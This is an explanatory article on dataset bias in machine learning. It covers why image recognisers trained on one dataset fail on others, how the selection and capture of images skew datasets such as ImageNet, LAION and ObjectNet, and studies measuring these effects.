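# Dataset bias: why models trained on one dataset fail on others, and the first multi-dataset remedies

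## What a dataset is meant to represent, and what dataset bias is

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the examples in a dataset and the part of the world that the dataset's makers want it to represent. The term is used mostly in machine learning, where a program called a model learns from examples. A model trained to recognise cars from photographs that nearly all show them from the side may do very well on new side views but poorly on cars seen head-on, and this weakness will not show up if the model is tested only on side views.

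Computer vision researchers had complained about individual image collections for years before Antonio Torralba of MIT and Alexei Efros of Carnegie Mellon took up the general problem. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), they trained object recognisers on one popular dataset, tested them on others, and found that scores fell sharply. A method proposed in 2012 learns from several datasets at once, with one set of weights shared by all of them and a separate bias vector for each.

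### Training data and test data

A dataset for supervised learning is a list of pairs (x, y), where x is an example, such as a photograph, and y is its label, such as "car" or "not car". Researchers fit a model to one part of the list, the training set, and score it on another part, the test set, which they hold back during training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

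The trick depends on an assumption that practitioners often treat as a footnote, as Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, remark. All the examples, for training and for testing, must be independent draws from one and the same distribution, P_D(x, y). (The usual abbreviation is IID, for "independent and identically distributed".) The quantity of interest is the model's true error rate on that distribution,

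$$L_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_D}[f(x) \neq y],$$

and the share of errors on n test examples estimates it:

$$\hat{L}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i].$$

With 10,000 test images and a true error rate of 5%, the measured error rate is within about 0.4 percentage points of the true rate 95 times in 100. Recht and colleagues, in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), call the soundness of this estimate arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning. They also admit that researchers can rarely give a precise definition of P_D, the distribution the data are drawn from. For a set of photographs, P_D is whatever the collection procedure tends to produce.

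Sculley and colleagues explain why the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution matters so much. A model cannot separate causes from mere correlations, and it may rely on any correlation in the training data. When the test data come from the same distribution, those correlations recur with the same strength, so relying on an accidental one does not hurt the model's performance. The test score is then a fair estimate of performance on more data from P_D, but it does not guarantee performance on data from anywhere else.

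MNIST, a very widely used dataset of handwritten digits, shows how the split between training and test data affects what a score measures. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the training digits in the original government data came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. The makers of MNIST shuffled the two sources together and split them again, which restored the IID assumption. An MNIST score therefore describes performance on this particular mixture of writers and doesn't show how well the same model would do on a third group.

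The first PASCAL VOC challenge, a 2005 competition in object recognition, used two test sets. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg and colleagues, 2006) reports that one came from a random split of the same standard sources as the training images, while the organisers gathered the other from new sources such as Google image search and local photographs. Entrants did worse on the images from new sources.

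Dataset bias is distinct from overfitting to a test set, which can happen when researchers tune their models against the same test images year after year. Sculley and colleagues were surprised at how little harm such tuning had done in practice. ImageNet models ranked nearly the same on freshly gathered images as on the old ones. Fresh test images guard against this overfitting, but they don't reduce dataset bias if researchers gather them in the same way as before.

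### The gap between a dataset and the visual world

Let P_W(x, y) be the distribution of images x and labels y in the visual world, the full range of scenes that people commonly see, and let P_D(x, y) be their distribution in a dataset D. Dataset bias means that P_D(x, y) ≠ P_W(x, y).

The definition concerns the procedure as well as the images it happened to yield. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, observe that any finite set of samples captures only some aspects of the visual world. That is true, but part of the shortfall is chance, and chance differences shrink as a dataset grows. Bias is the part that would remain if the makers went on collecting for ever in the same way. This matches the statistician's use of the word, which Hoiem, in the lecture *Data Bias and Fair ML*, gives as an estimate that misses the true value even with infinite samples.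 (Machine learning has another use, in the "bias-variance trade-off", for a model too simple to fit the data. It has nothing to do with dataset bias.)

It follows that a bigger dataset need not be a fairer one. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, define a target population of N images, all those that could ever reach the model in use, and the model's true accuracy as its average over every one of them,

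$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i,$$

where p_i is 1 if the model gets image i right and 0 if it does not. Nobody can compute this, so everyone estimates it from a sample. Goldman and Tsotsos stress how small the sample is. A billion images out of a population of 10²⁰ is one in a hundred billion.

A dataset's small share of all images is not much of a concern by itself, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the share of the population it covers. This is why pollsters can survey only a few thousand people. A stronger concern is that image datasets are not random samples. Their makers typically choose a list of categories, decide how many images they want in each, and collect them from search engines or their own cameras. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling. Adding images from the same search engine does not make such a sample more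 accurate in the way that more random draws would.

Goldman and Tsotsos's conclusion that dataset bias is an unsolvable problem seems too strong as a general claim. In one of their own examples, a researcher collects every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. If X-rays there change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays. A fair sample is therefore possible when the target population is narrow, but the visual world is about as broad a target as anyone could choose.

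Torralba and Efros acknowledge that a bias-free representation makes little sense without a specified observer and task, since a bird perceives something quite different from a human. They take the visual world to be the environments that people typically encounter, and the task to be detecting common objects. Even then, nobody can measure the gap between P_D and P_W directly, because that would require a sample of the visual world, which would be another dataset and could have biases of its own.

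Researchers therefore compare datasets with one another, and the inference they can draw runs in one direction only. For any distance d between distributions that obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d(P_A, P_B) \le d(P_A, P_W) + d(P_B, P_W).$$

If datasets A and B lie a distance δ apart, at least one of them is δ/2 or more from the visual world, but the comparison does not show which. Even if A and B agree, both may be biased in the same way. Torralba and Efros suspected that photographers' habits might be similar across all the datasets they examined, which would be a bias of this kind. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) keep the idea that unbiased samples of one world should be hard to tell apart, but warn in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that a model can separate large web datasets by traces of image resolution, relying little on what the photographs show.

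Dataset bias in this sense is different from social prejudice in data. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) give the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely biased as a picture of the world. A dataset can also have both problems. TIMIT, a speech dataset from the late 1980s, was a poor sample of American speakers and was also unfair to particular groups of them. Most of its 630 speakers were employees of Texas Instruments at the time, 578 were White, and about 70% were men. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan connect that make-up with the racial and demographic disparities in the performance of early speech recognisers.

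### Features, classifiers and scores

Around 2011, object recognisers usually learned from feature vectors rather than raw photographs. A separate program first turned each image into a feature vector, a list of m numbers that describes it. The simplest example is a thumbnail of 32 by 32 grey pixels, which gives 1,024 numbers. Other methods counted edge directions in small patches of the image, and after 2012 researchers increasingly took features from the inner layers of a neural network.

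A linear support vector machine (SVM) scores a feature vector x by a weighted sum, w · x, and the sign of the sum gives the predicted label, +1 for "car" and −1 for "not car". Training chooses the weights w that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_j \xi_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_j\, w \cdot x_j \ge 1 - \xi_j,\ \ \xi_j \ge 0.$$

Keeping ‖w‖ small makes the margin between the two classes wide. Each slack value ξ_j is how far example j falls short of that margin, and the constant C sets how heavily these shortfalls are penalized.

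Average precision (AP) measures how well a model ranks images that contain the object above those that do not. For each image that contains the object, we compute the share of images ranked at or above it that contain the object, and AP is the average of these shares. If the only two car photographs come first and third, AP is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. A random ranking scores roughly the share of test images that contain the object. Torralba and Efros tested car classification on 50 photographs with a car and 1,000 without, so chance was about 0.05, or 5 on their 0-to-100 scale.

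Classification and detection are different tasks, and their scores are not comparable. In *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (2010), Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues define classification as deciding whether an image contains any instance of a class, and detection as finding where the instances are and drawing a bounding box around each. Torralba and Efros note that detection amounts to classifying boxes instead of whole images. But detection involves far more negatives, and more varied ones. Their detection tests used 10 positives and 20,000 negatives.

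### Six datasets and their history

Torralba and Efros picked six datasets for their main experiments because researchers were actively using all of them and they had some labelled objects in common, including cars and people. Later work on dataset bias reused several of them.

| Dataset | Source of the images | Typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | Google searches, then cleaning by hand | One object, centred, in a stereotyped pose, with little clutter |
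| MSRC (Microsoft Research Cambridge) | Researchers' own collecting | A large, well-lit object near the centre |
| LabelMe | Researchers' own collecting, with labels from volunteers through a web tool | A scene with many objects, not all of them labelled |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | Flickr, through keyword searches for 20 classes | A personal snapshot, with objects in many sizes and poses |
| SUN09 | The internet | A whole scene |
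| ImageNet | Search engines and Flickr, with labels from paid online workers | A picture of one named thing, out of thousands of categories |

Torralba and Efros describe the history of image datasets as a series of reactions to the faults of earlier ones. In 1972 researchers digitised a *Playboy* centrefold, the test image known as Lena, as a relief from dull laboratory stock. The makers of COIL-100 photographed a hundred household objects on a black background as they moved from recognition by geometric models, which had dealt mostly with staplers, to learning from appearance, which could handle textured objects such as a Tylenol bottle. Black backgrounds then looked too simple, so researchers moved to professional photographs such as the Corel stock collection. Those looked too professional, so the makers of Caltech-101 took images from the internet. MSRC and LabelMe used scenes with many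 objects, in reaction to Caltech-101's single, centred objects. The organisers of PASCAL VOC wanted stricter rules for training and testing, and the makers of Tiny Images, ImageNet and SUN09 thought that all earlier datasets were too small.

Torralba and Efros saw this as progress but also as "a bit of a vicious cycle", in which each new dataset turned out to have much the same biases in a different form. For example, they list MSRC as a reaction against datasets that put the object in the middle of the frame, yet Everingham and colleagues, who had used MSRC images in the 2006 PASCAL challenge, found that the objects in them tended to be large, well lit and central. For 2007 they took all their images from Flickr, because its users had not taken their photographs with recognition research in mind. Flickr returned the most recent matches first and the organisers searched in January, so the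 dataset contained an unusual number of Christmas trees. They added random dates to the 2008 searches.

After 2012, as Liu and He describe, researchers stopped treating ImageNet as a task to solve and began to use it as a small sample of the whole visual world, from which a neural network could learn features for other purposes. Larger datasets were then built with that aim from the start, including YFCC, with 100 million Flickr images, and DataComp, with a billion images and captions from the web. Many of these have no division into training and test sets. Their makers can hardly excuse a gap between P_D and P_W by saying that they only meant to define a narrow task.

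### Four causes

Torralba and Efros named four likely causes of the differences they found:

- Selection bias arises when the makers find and keep some kinds of image more readily than others.
- Capture bias arises when photographers tend to record objects in similar ways, for instance from the same angle or in the centre of the frame.
- Label bias, or category bias, arises when categories have vague edges and annotators apply them differently.
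- Negative set bias arises when the images without the object cover too little of what a model must tell the object apart from.

Tommasi and colleagues relate these causes to the two factors of the joint distribution, P_D(x, y) = P_D(x) P_D(y | x). They associate capture bias mainly with shifts in P_D(x), the mix of images, and label bias and negative set bias with shifts in P_D(y | x), the label given to an image. The division is rough, since a different negative set also changes the mix of images, but it matters for remedies. Features that depend on the object and not on the camera could in principle remove a shift in P_D(x), but they cannot resolve a disagreement between two groups of annotators who label the same patch of ground "grass" and "lawn" respectively.

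## Selection: how choosing the examples biases a dataset

Selection can bias a dataset even when every image is sharp, genuine and correctly labelled. Torralba and Efros found it surprising that recognisers trained on one dataset did so badly on others, since most of the makers had taken their images from the internet. But a shared source does not guarantee similar datasets, because the makers used different search queries and discarded different images.

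### From a web search to a final set

ImageNet is a typical example of how images are chosen for a dataset, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) retraces the process in detail. The ImageNet team took its training images from several search engines, but its validation images, on which most papers report their scores, came almost entirely from Flickr. The search queries came from WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into sets, each ImageNet class being one such set. The team searched for every synonym, and where this gave too few images, they added a word from the parent category or translated the query into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch or Italian.

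Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs, then picked out the candidates that showed the class. The team kept an image if enough workers had picked it, and the threshold varied by class. Roughly one candidate in ten was good enough for the final set.

Each step keeps some images and drops others, and Bayes' rule gives the effect. Let p(x) be the distribution of images before a step, and p(kept | x) the chance that image x survives it. Then

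$$p(x \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{p(x)\; p(\text{kept} \mid x)}{p(\text{kept})},$$

where p(kept) is the share of all images that survive. If every image has the same chance of surviving, the last two terms cancel and the distribution stays as it was. Bias arises when the chance of surviving depends on the image.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 car photographs has 500 side views and 500 front views. A search engine returns 75% of the side views and 50% of the front views, and annotators then keep 80% of the side views they are given and 30% of the front views. The rates multiply, so 60% of the side views (300 photographs) and 15% of the front views (75) survive. Side views now make up 300 of the 375 remaining photographs, or 80%, up from half. The search favoured side views by 3 to 2 and the annotators by 8 to 3, for a combined ratio of 4 to 1.

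Selection also changes test scores. A model that recognises 95% of cars seen from the side and 60% of those seen from the front would score 88% on the final set and 77.5% on the original mixture.

If the makers knew the survival rates, they could correct the bias by counting each front view four times as heavily as each side view. They rarely know these rates, which depend on a search engine's ranking and the judgement of thousands of workers. Reweighting also can't correct for a kind of image that never survives, because the dataset has no examples of it.

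### Repeating ImageNet's procedure

Recht and colleagues tried to build a second ImageNet validation set by repeating the original collection process. They searched Flickr with the WordNet synonyms for each class, at first for photographs from the year after the original collection ended. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" and "interestingness" orderings might rely on models trained on ImageNet, which would favour images that such models already recognise. Sorting by date filled the class "horizontal bar", a piece of gymnastics equipment, with near-identical pictures from the 2012 Olympics, which they had to remove.

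Recht and colleagues showed 208,145 candidate images to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with at least ten workers for each image. An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who pick it as an example of its class. The grids also included some original validation images, so the same workers judged both old and new. For each class, the researchers then drew ten new images whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the old ones. They checked all 10,000 by hand and replaced the faulty ones, which took 33 rounds.

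Every model tested did worse on the new set, ImageNetV2, and most lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. The best model fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the model's five top guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress on that measure.

They split the difference between the error on the old test set S and on the new one S′ into three parts, where D and D′ are the distributions behind the two sets:

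$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The last term is due to chance and is at most about one point with 10,000 images. The term L_S − L_D measures how much years of tuning on the old test images had inflated the models' scores. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. Each extra point on the old set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If tuning were the main cause, newer models should have lost more, because they came after more of it. This left the middle term, the difference between the two distributions, as the leading explanation, although Recht and colleagues could not rule out a loss from tuning that was the same for all models.

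A further experiment showed how much the filter alone can do. From the same pool of candidates they drew two more test sets, with stricter rules:

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any images with a frequency of 0.7 or more | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

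All three sets hold correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet the scores on them differ by 14 points, about the same spread as among all the post-2012 convolutional networks that Recht and colleagues tested. Models find images easier when people agree on them more readily. The top row is puzzling because the matched set should have been no harder than ImageNet, whose original images had an average frequency of 0.71.

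Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that noise in the workers' judgements had biased the matching. The share of ten workers who pick an image is an unbiased but noisy estimate of how often workers in general would pick it. The Flickr candidates included many poor examples of their class, while the ImageNet images had already passed a filter. So when the same share of workers picked a Flickr image and an ImageNet image, the Flickr image was, on average, a worse example of its class.

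As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of the candidate images are doubtful ones that half of all workers would pick, and 10% are clear ones that 90% of workers would pick. Suppose ImageNet has the reverse proportions. Among images that exactly eight of ten workers picked, about two thirds of the candidates would be doubtful, compared with one in forty of the ImageNet images. Matching the datasets on the measured fraction of workers who picked each image would therefore put many more doubtful images in the new dataset than in ImageNet.

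In the simplest model that Engstrom and colleagues worked out, the true selection frequencies s in the new set follow a mixture,

$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\, p_{\text{Flickr}}(s),$$

where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the spread of frequencies among the Flickr candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the mixture is still unfiltered Flickr. More workers make that share smaller, but no finite number removes it.

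Engstrom and colleagues then measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the earlier measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead, at 73% to 71%. Both figures rose, probably because they screened their workers. After reweighting the new set to match the old one in true frequency and correcting for the remaining noise, they estimated the drop at 3.6 ± 1.5 points instead of 11.7. When they repeated the matching on the original data with five workers' answers per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, which also suggests that noise had inflated it.

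The correction attributes most of the drop to selection. About eight of the twelve points come from images on which people agree less readily, which got in even though a careful team was trying to keep the mixture the same. The correction does weaken the argument about tuning. After the correction, a point gained on the old set goes with 1.01 points on the new one, give or take 0.09, so newer models no longer clearly lose less. The remaining 3.6 points may not reflect a real difference between the photographs. Engstrom and colleagues did not account for some workers picking more images than others. Also, workers in both the original project and the replication had approved the ImageNet images, while only the replication's workers had approved the new ones.

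### ImageNet rebuilt from captions

ImageNetV2 contains new images collected with ImageNet's method. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) changed the method instead, asking what ImageNet would look like if its makers had chosen images by their captions alone.

They started from LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million web images, each paired with its accompanying text. Its makers had checked the pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained CLIP to place an image's embedding close to its caption's. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

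Shirali and Hardt matched LAION images to ImageNet classes by their captions. A caption had to contain one of the WordNet synonyms for the class, which 21 million captions did. Its CLIP text embedding also had to have a similarity of at least 0.82 to that of the class's WordNet name and definition. The similarity test is for words with several meanings, such as "puma", which is a WordNet synonym for cougar but on the web is mostly a brand. Shirali and Hardt also dropped images that fitted more than one class, images that LAION marks as unsafe, and images in which the class name appears as text. This left LAIONet, with 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

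Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet when every class counted equally, and another 5 to 10 points lower when classes were weighted by how common they are in LAIONet. The LAIONet images did not seem to be harder in themselves, since CLIP's scores on the two sets differed by only 2 points when it was given just the names and definitions of the classes.

Shirali and Hardt again used CLIP embeddings, this time to measure how similar the images within a class are to one another. In almost two thirds of the classes, the LAIONet images were significantly more varied than the ImageNet ones, and the models did worst in the classes where LAIONet's extra variety was greatest.

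Their explanation is causal. A class Y gives rise to an image X and a caption T. In LAIONet the decision to keep an image, S, depends only on the caption, so that

$$p(x \mid y, S=1) = \sum_t p(x \mid y, t)\; p(t \mid y, S=1).$$

Selecting images by caption alone can change how common each caption is, but not which images go with a given caption. The caption "our new car" goes with side views and front views alike, so both are kept at the same rate. Shirali and Hardt call the caption an information bottleneck, because it contains so little information about the picture. Annotators who look at the picture can respond to anything in it, including whether it shows the sort of car they expect. The chance of being selected then depends directly on the image x, and the class can shrink to its most typical examples.

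Three further experiments support an arrow from image to selection in ImageNet:

- They compared the three versions of ImageNetV2. The version with the lowest selection frequency was about as varied as LAIONet. As the frequency rose, the images became less varied and more like ImageNet.
- They looked at the original Flickr text of about a third of the ImageNet training images, which other researchers had recovered. Most of these texts fitted their class well, but many did not, and a poorly fitting text was on average closer to at least 5% of the other classes. A search through the text alone would hardly have put such images where they are.
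- For each recovered text they found the LAION image with the most similar caption. The resulting images were still significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes.

The evidence for the direction of the effect is good, and the drop persisted when the method changed. It was 10 to 15 points with the text model MPNet in place of CLIP, and 7 to 10 points with only the 50 best-matching images per class. The size of the effect is less certain. Nobody checked the 822,000 labels one by one, so wrong labels may account for some of the lost points. The recovered Flickr texts may also lack words that the search engines used at the time.

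The causal explanation is also incomplete, because LAIONet was not quite selected by text alone. LAION had already excluded every pair whose image and caption had a CLIP similarity below 0.3, and that score depends on the image. CLIP's equal success on the two sets is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since one of them had been filtered using CLIP.

### Filtering by an image-text model

The CLIP filter has become a standard tool, since no one can look at billions of images by hand and much of the text that accompanies images on the web is useless as a description. For an image x with caption c, CLIP embeddings f(x) and g(c), and a threshold τ, the rule is

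$$p(\text{kept} \mid x, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(f(x), g(c)) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that LAION-400M used a threshold τ of 0.3, and LAION's later set of two billion English pairs used 0.28. DataComp kept the best-scoring 30% of a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Dataset makers chose such thresholds to raise the scores of the models they trained afterwards, and a main measure was ImageNet accuracy. A filter tuned this way can pass on ImageNet's selection biases to a dataset that contains none of its images.

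Hong and colleagues applied the DataComp filter to 12.8 million pairs from that pool and measured which kinds passed. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed, against 30% of all pairs. By the selection formula, filtering raises their share to 0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30, or about 57%. CLIP learned from English text, so good captions in other languages tend to score low. After English, Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French passed at the highest rates. The filter also removed a larger share of images from websites in non-Western countries. Among pairs with English text, that gap was smaller but did not always disappear.

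Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any kind of website, 20 points above the next highest. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity words. Among 11,000 images with a single face, those that Amazon's face-analysis software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which filtering removes a larger share of a group that is already scarce.

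Their labels are rough, because software guessed gender and keywords stood in for identity, and they do not claim that the filter responds to the groups themselves. It may keep some groups more often because some websites write better captions. The reason does not affect the make-up of the dataset, because the formula contains only the rates at which the filter keeps each group.

Researchers cannot easily find out why CLIP scores one pair above another, because OpenAI has not released the data on which it trained the model. The appendix of *LAION-5B* (2022) acknowledges that this makes the bias introduced by the filter hard to assess. According to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), each of the 400 million training pairs had to contain an entry from a list of common words, word pairs and names taken from Wikipedia and WordNet,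 and no entry could account for more than 20,000 pairs. Hong and colleagues suspect that a CLIP filter partly reproduces the mixture of its own training data. This would fit their results, but they cannot test it without the data.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested how such filtering affects the models trained afterwards. They gathered 100 billion image-text pairs with no quality filter and made three training sets of 5 billion pairs each: one filtered by CLIP, one filtered by a classifier trained on the raw multilingual data, and a random sample of the English pairs. Models trained on the CLIP-filtered set did best on the usual benchmarks, such as ImageNet, which lean towards Western countries. On tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects from around the world, models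 trained on either filtered set did worse than those trained on the random sample. Since that sample was all in English, the loss can't be due to language alone.

The same experiments partly contradict the rule that a bigger dataset is no fairer. Going from 10 to 100 billion unfiltered pairs, with the same amount of computing, raised one model's accuracy at guessing the country of a household photograph from 35.9% to 41.7%, but did not significantly improve results on the usual benchmarks. A model needs a certain absolute number of examples to learn rare things, and a larger raw sample supplies them. But a larger sample doesn't change the proportions. When the models had to label random ImageNet images "male" or "female", they chose "male" about 85% of the time at every scale.

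Automatic filtering does not always improve a model's performance. *FineVision* (2025), which presents an open collection of training data for vision-language models, rated its examples with prompt-based quality scores and found that removing the low-rated ones generally gave no improvement over training on the full collection. The paper limits this conclusion to its own quality scores, and other teams have reported gains from other filters.

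*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that a model filtering its own training data tends to pick the samples that confirm what it has already learned. Each round of filtering would then multiply the odds in favour of familiar images again, as the search engine and the annotators did with the cars. The researchers use data mixing to prevent this. They also suggest balancing the data by region, language and culture before filtering, and filtering some groups less strictly than others.

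## Capture: how recording the examples biases a dataset

Capture bias enters a dataset before anyone searches for or filters the examples. Someone who wants a good photograph of a teapot usually stands it upright in the middle of the frame, filling much of the picture, in decent light and probably on a kitchen table. The camera's lens, sensor and file compression add further regularities.

These habits do harm in two ways. If nearly all the photographs share a property, such as a side view, the model gets no practice with anything else. If the property varies with the class, it becomes a clue to the label. Let m be such a property, for instance the background or the camera. Bayes' rule gives

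$$P_D(y \mid m) = \frac{P_D(m \mid y)\,P_D(y)}{P_D(m)},$$

so m is informative about y whenever P_D(m | y) differs between classes. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cars and motorbikes, and 80% of the cars but only 20% of the motorbikes are on a street. Answering "car" whenever there is a street would then be right four times out of five, and it would stop working wherever motorbikes are parked on streets as often as cars.

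### Pose and framing

Torralba found a simple way to make shared poses visible, which Ponce and colleagues describe. He resized all the images of a Caltech-101 class to 150 by 128 pixels and averaged them pixel by pixel:

$$A(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i(u),$$

where x_i(u) is the colour of image i at position u. If the objects had appeared in many places, sizes and orientations, the average would have been a nearly uniform blur. He did this for 100 classes, and a person could still recognise the object in many of the averages, because the poses were so alike.

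This regularity made the dataset easier than it looked. One baseline method shrank the images to a common size and compared their grey values position by position. It classified 16% of Caltech-101 images correctly, while guessing among 101 classes would get about 1% right. The first published method, in 2004, had reached only 17%. By 2006 the best methods reached about 60%, but Ponce and colleagues doubted that the rise by itself meant better models of objects.

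The average images for the ten classes of the 2006 PASCAL challenge were much more uniform, with the objects barely visible. This is some evidence of variety, but a dataset can have a blurred average and still be biased. For example, cars photographed only from the side would average to a blur if they stood in different parts of the frame.

Torralba and Efros compared cars across five datasets by looking at the ones that a model scored as most distinctive of each. Caltech-101 strongly favored side views, ImageNet favored racing cars, and PASCAL showed cars from unusual viewpoints. The SUN09 and LabelMe cars looked alike, except that small objects often hid part of the LabelMe cars. The racing cars are arguably an effect of selection, since they concern which cars got into the dataset and not how they were photographed. In practice, selection and capture are hard to separate, because a search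 engine can only return the views that photographers chose to take.

Torralba and Efros also noticed that almost all the mugs in a Google image search had their handles on the right. This is one of the few capture biases with an easy remedy. Adding a mirror image of every photograph makes the two directions equally common, although it also reverses any writing on the mugs. Small shifts, distortions or automatic crops can reduce the bias towards centred objects. But none of these operations can produce a view that nobody photographed. Mirroring a photograph of a car's left side makes it look like the right side, but doesn't show the front.

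### Object or background?

In the 2005 PASCAL challenge, several teams did well at determining whether an image contained a car, a bicycle, a motorbike or a person, but results for locating the object were poor. Ponce and colleagues suspected that the models were partly recognising the surroundings, and they report an experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues that tested this.

Zhang's team used a bag-of-features classifier, a common design at the time. It finds distinctive small patches in an image, describes each by its pattern of edges, and groups similar patches into clusters. An SVM then learns to classify images from the cluster centres and their relative sizes. The classifier does not separate an object from its surroundings, but the PASCAL images came with marked object regions, so the researchers could label patches inside a region as object features and the rest as background features.

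They first trained and tested on background features alone. On the easier of the challenge's two test sets, the random split, the background was often enough to identify the class. Most car images, for example, contained a street, a parking lot or a building. On the harder set, whose images came from new sources, the background was much less useful, and for bicycles it did about as well as chance. This set was therefore harder partly because its backgrounds were less related to its objects.

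They then put the object features back and varied the backgrounds. In one version they shuffled the backgrounds among all the images, so that a face might get the background of a car. In another they took every background from a fixed camera pointed at a natural scene, where only the light, the trees and the clouds changed. The table gives the results for recognising people on the easier test set. The results for the other classes and for the harder test set were similar.

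| Background in training | Background in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (object only) | None | Highest |
| Fixed-camera scene | Fixed-camera scene | Almost as high |
| Original | Original | No better than the object alone |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | Lowest |
| Original or shuffled | Original | Best results on the original images |
| None, or fixed-camera scene | Original | Lower |
| Original | None, or fixed-camera scene | Higher than on the original images |
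| Original | Shuffled | Sharp drop |

The original backgrounds contained information about the class, yet a classifier given them performed no better than one given only the object, and it performed much worse when the backgrounds changed. Training on shuffled backgrounds did not hurt performance on the original images, and it gave better results there than training on clean cut-outs, probably because the classifier had to learn to find an object amid clutter.

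Ponce and colleagues concluded that when the test images differ from the training images, it usually helps to train on the most difficult data available. They limit this conclusion to classifiers that mix object and background features. They think a method designed to use context, such as one that looks for cars where there are roads, might well benefit from doing so.

### ObjectNet

Shuffling features breaks the link between object and background only after the photographs exist. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, tried to break such links as the photographs were taken. They paid nearly 6,000 Mechanical Turk workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. Each worker got the name of an object but, with a couple of exceptions, no picture of one, so that an example would not influence which object they chose. Instructions on the worker's phone then specified a random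 room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and rotation (one of 50). An animated box showed how to turn the object and stayed on the screen so the worker could line the object up with it.

The workers sent in 95,824 photographs for ObjectNet, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 classes. The most common fault, in 23% of the photographs, was that the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms of use forbid training models on it.

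In some ways ObjectNet's images are easier than ImageNet's, since the object is usually near the centre and seldom hidden. Barbu and colleagues nevertheless found that all six ImageNet-trained networks they tested, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet across the 113 classes the two datasets share. ResNet-152, a widely used network, got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95% right.

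How much each factor contributed is less clear than the paper suggests. For each class, Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged over classes. The best room beat the worst by about 15 points, and the same method gave gaps of about 20 points for rotation and 15 for camera angle. Ranking produces a gap even from noise, although they argue that the gaps would be close to zero if the factors made no difference. Each class has about 160 images, or about 40 per room. If a network were right 29% of the time in every room, the best and worst of four such groups would still differ by about 15 points on average, or slightly less if some classes are easier than others. So the gap for rooms could be mostly chance. Their finding that the better conditions alone nearly restore ImageNet-level accuracy has the same weakness.

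None of this affects the overall drop, which is far too large to be due to chance. But part of the drop may come from things the researchers did not randomise, such as cheap phone cameras, poor light and unusual examples of an object.

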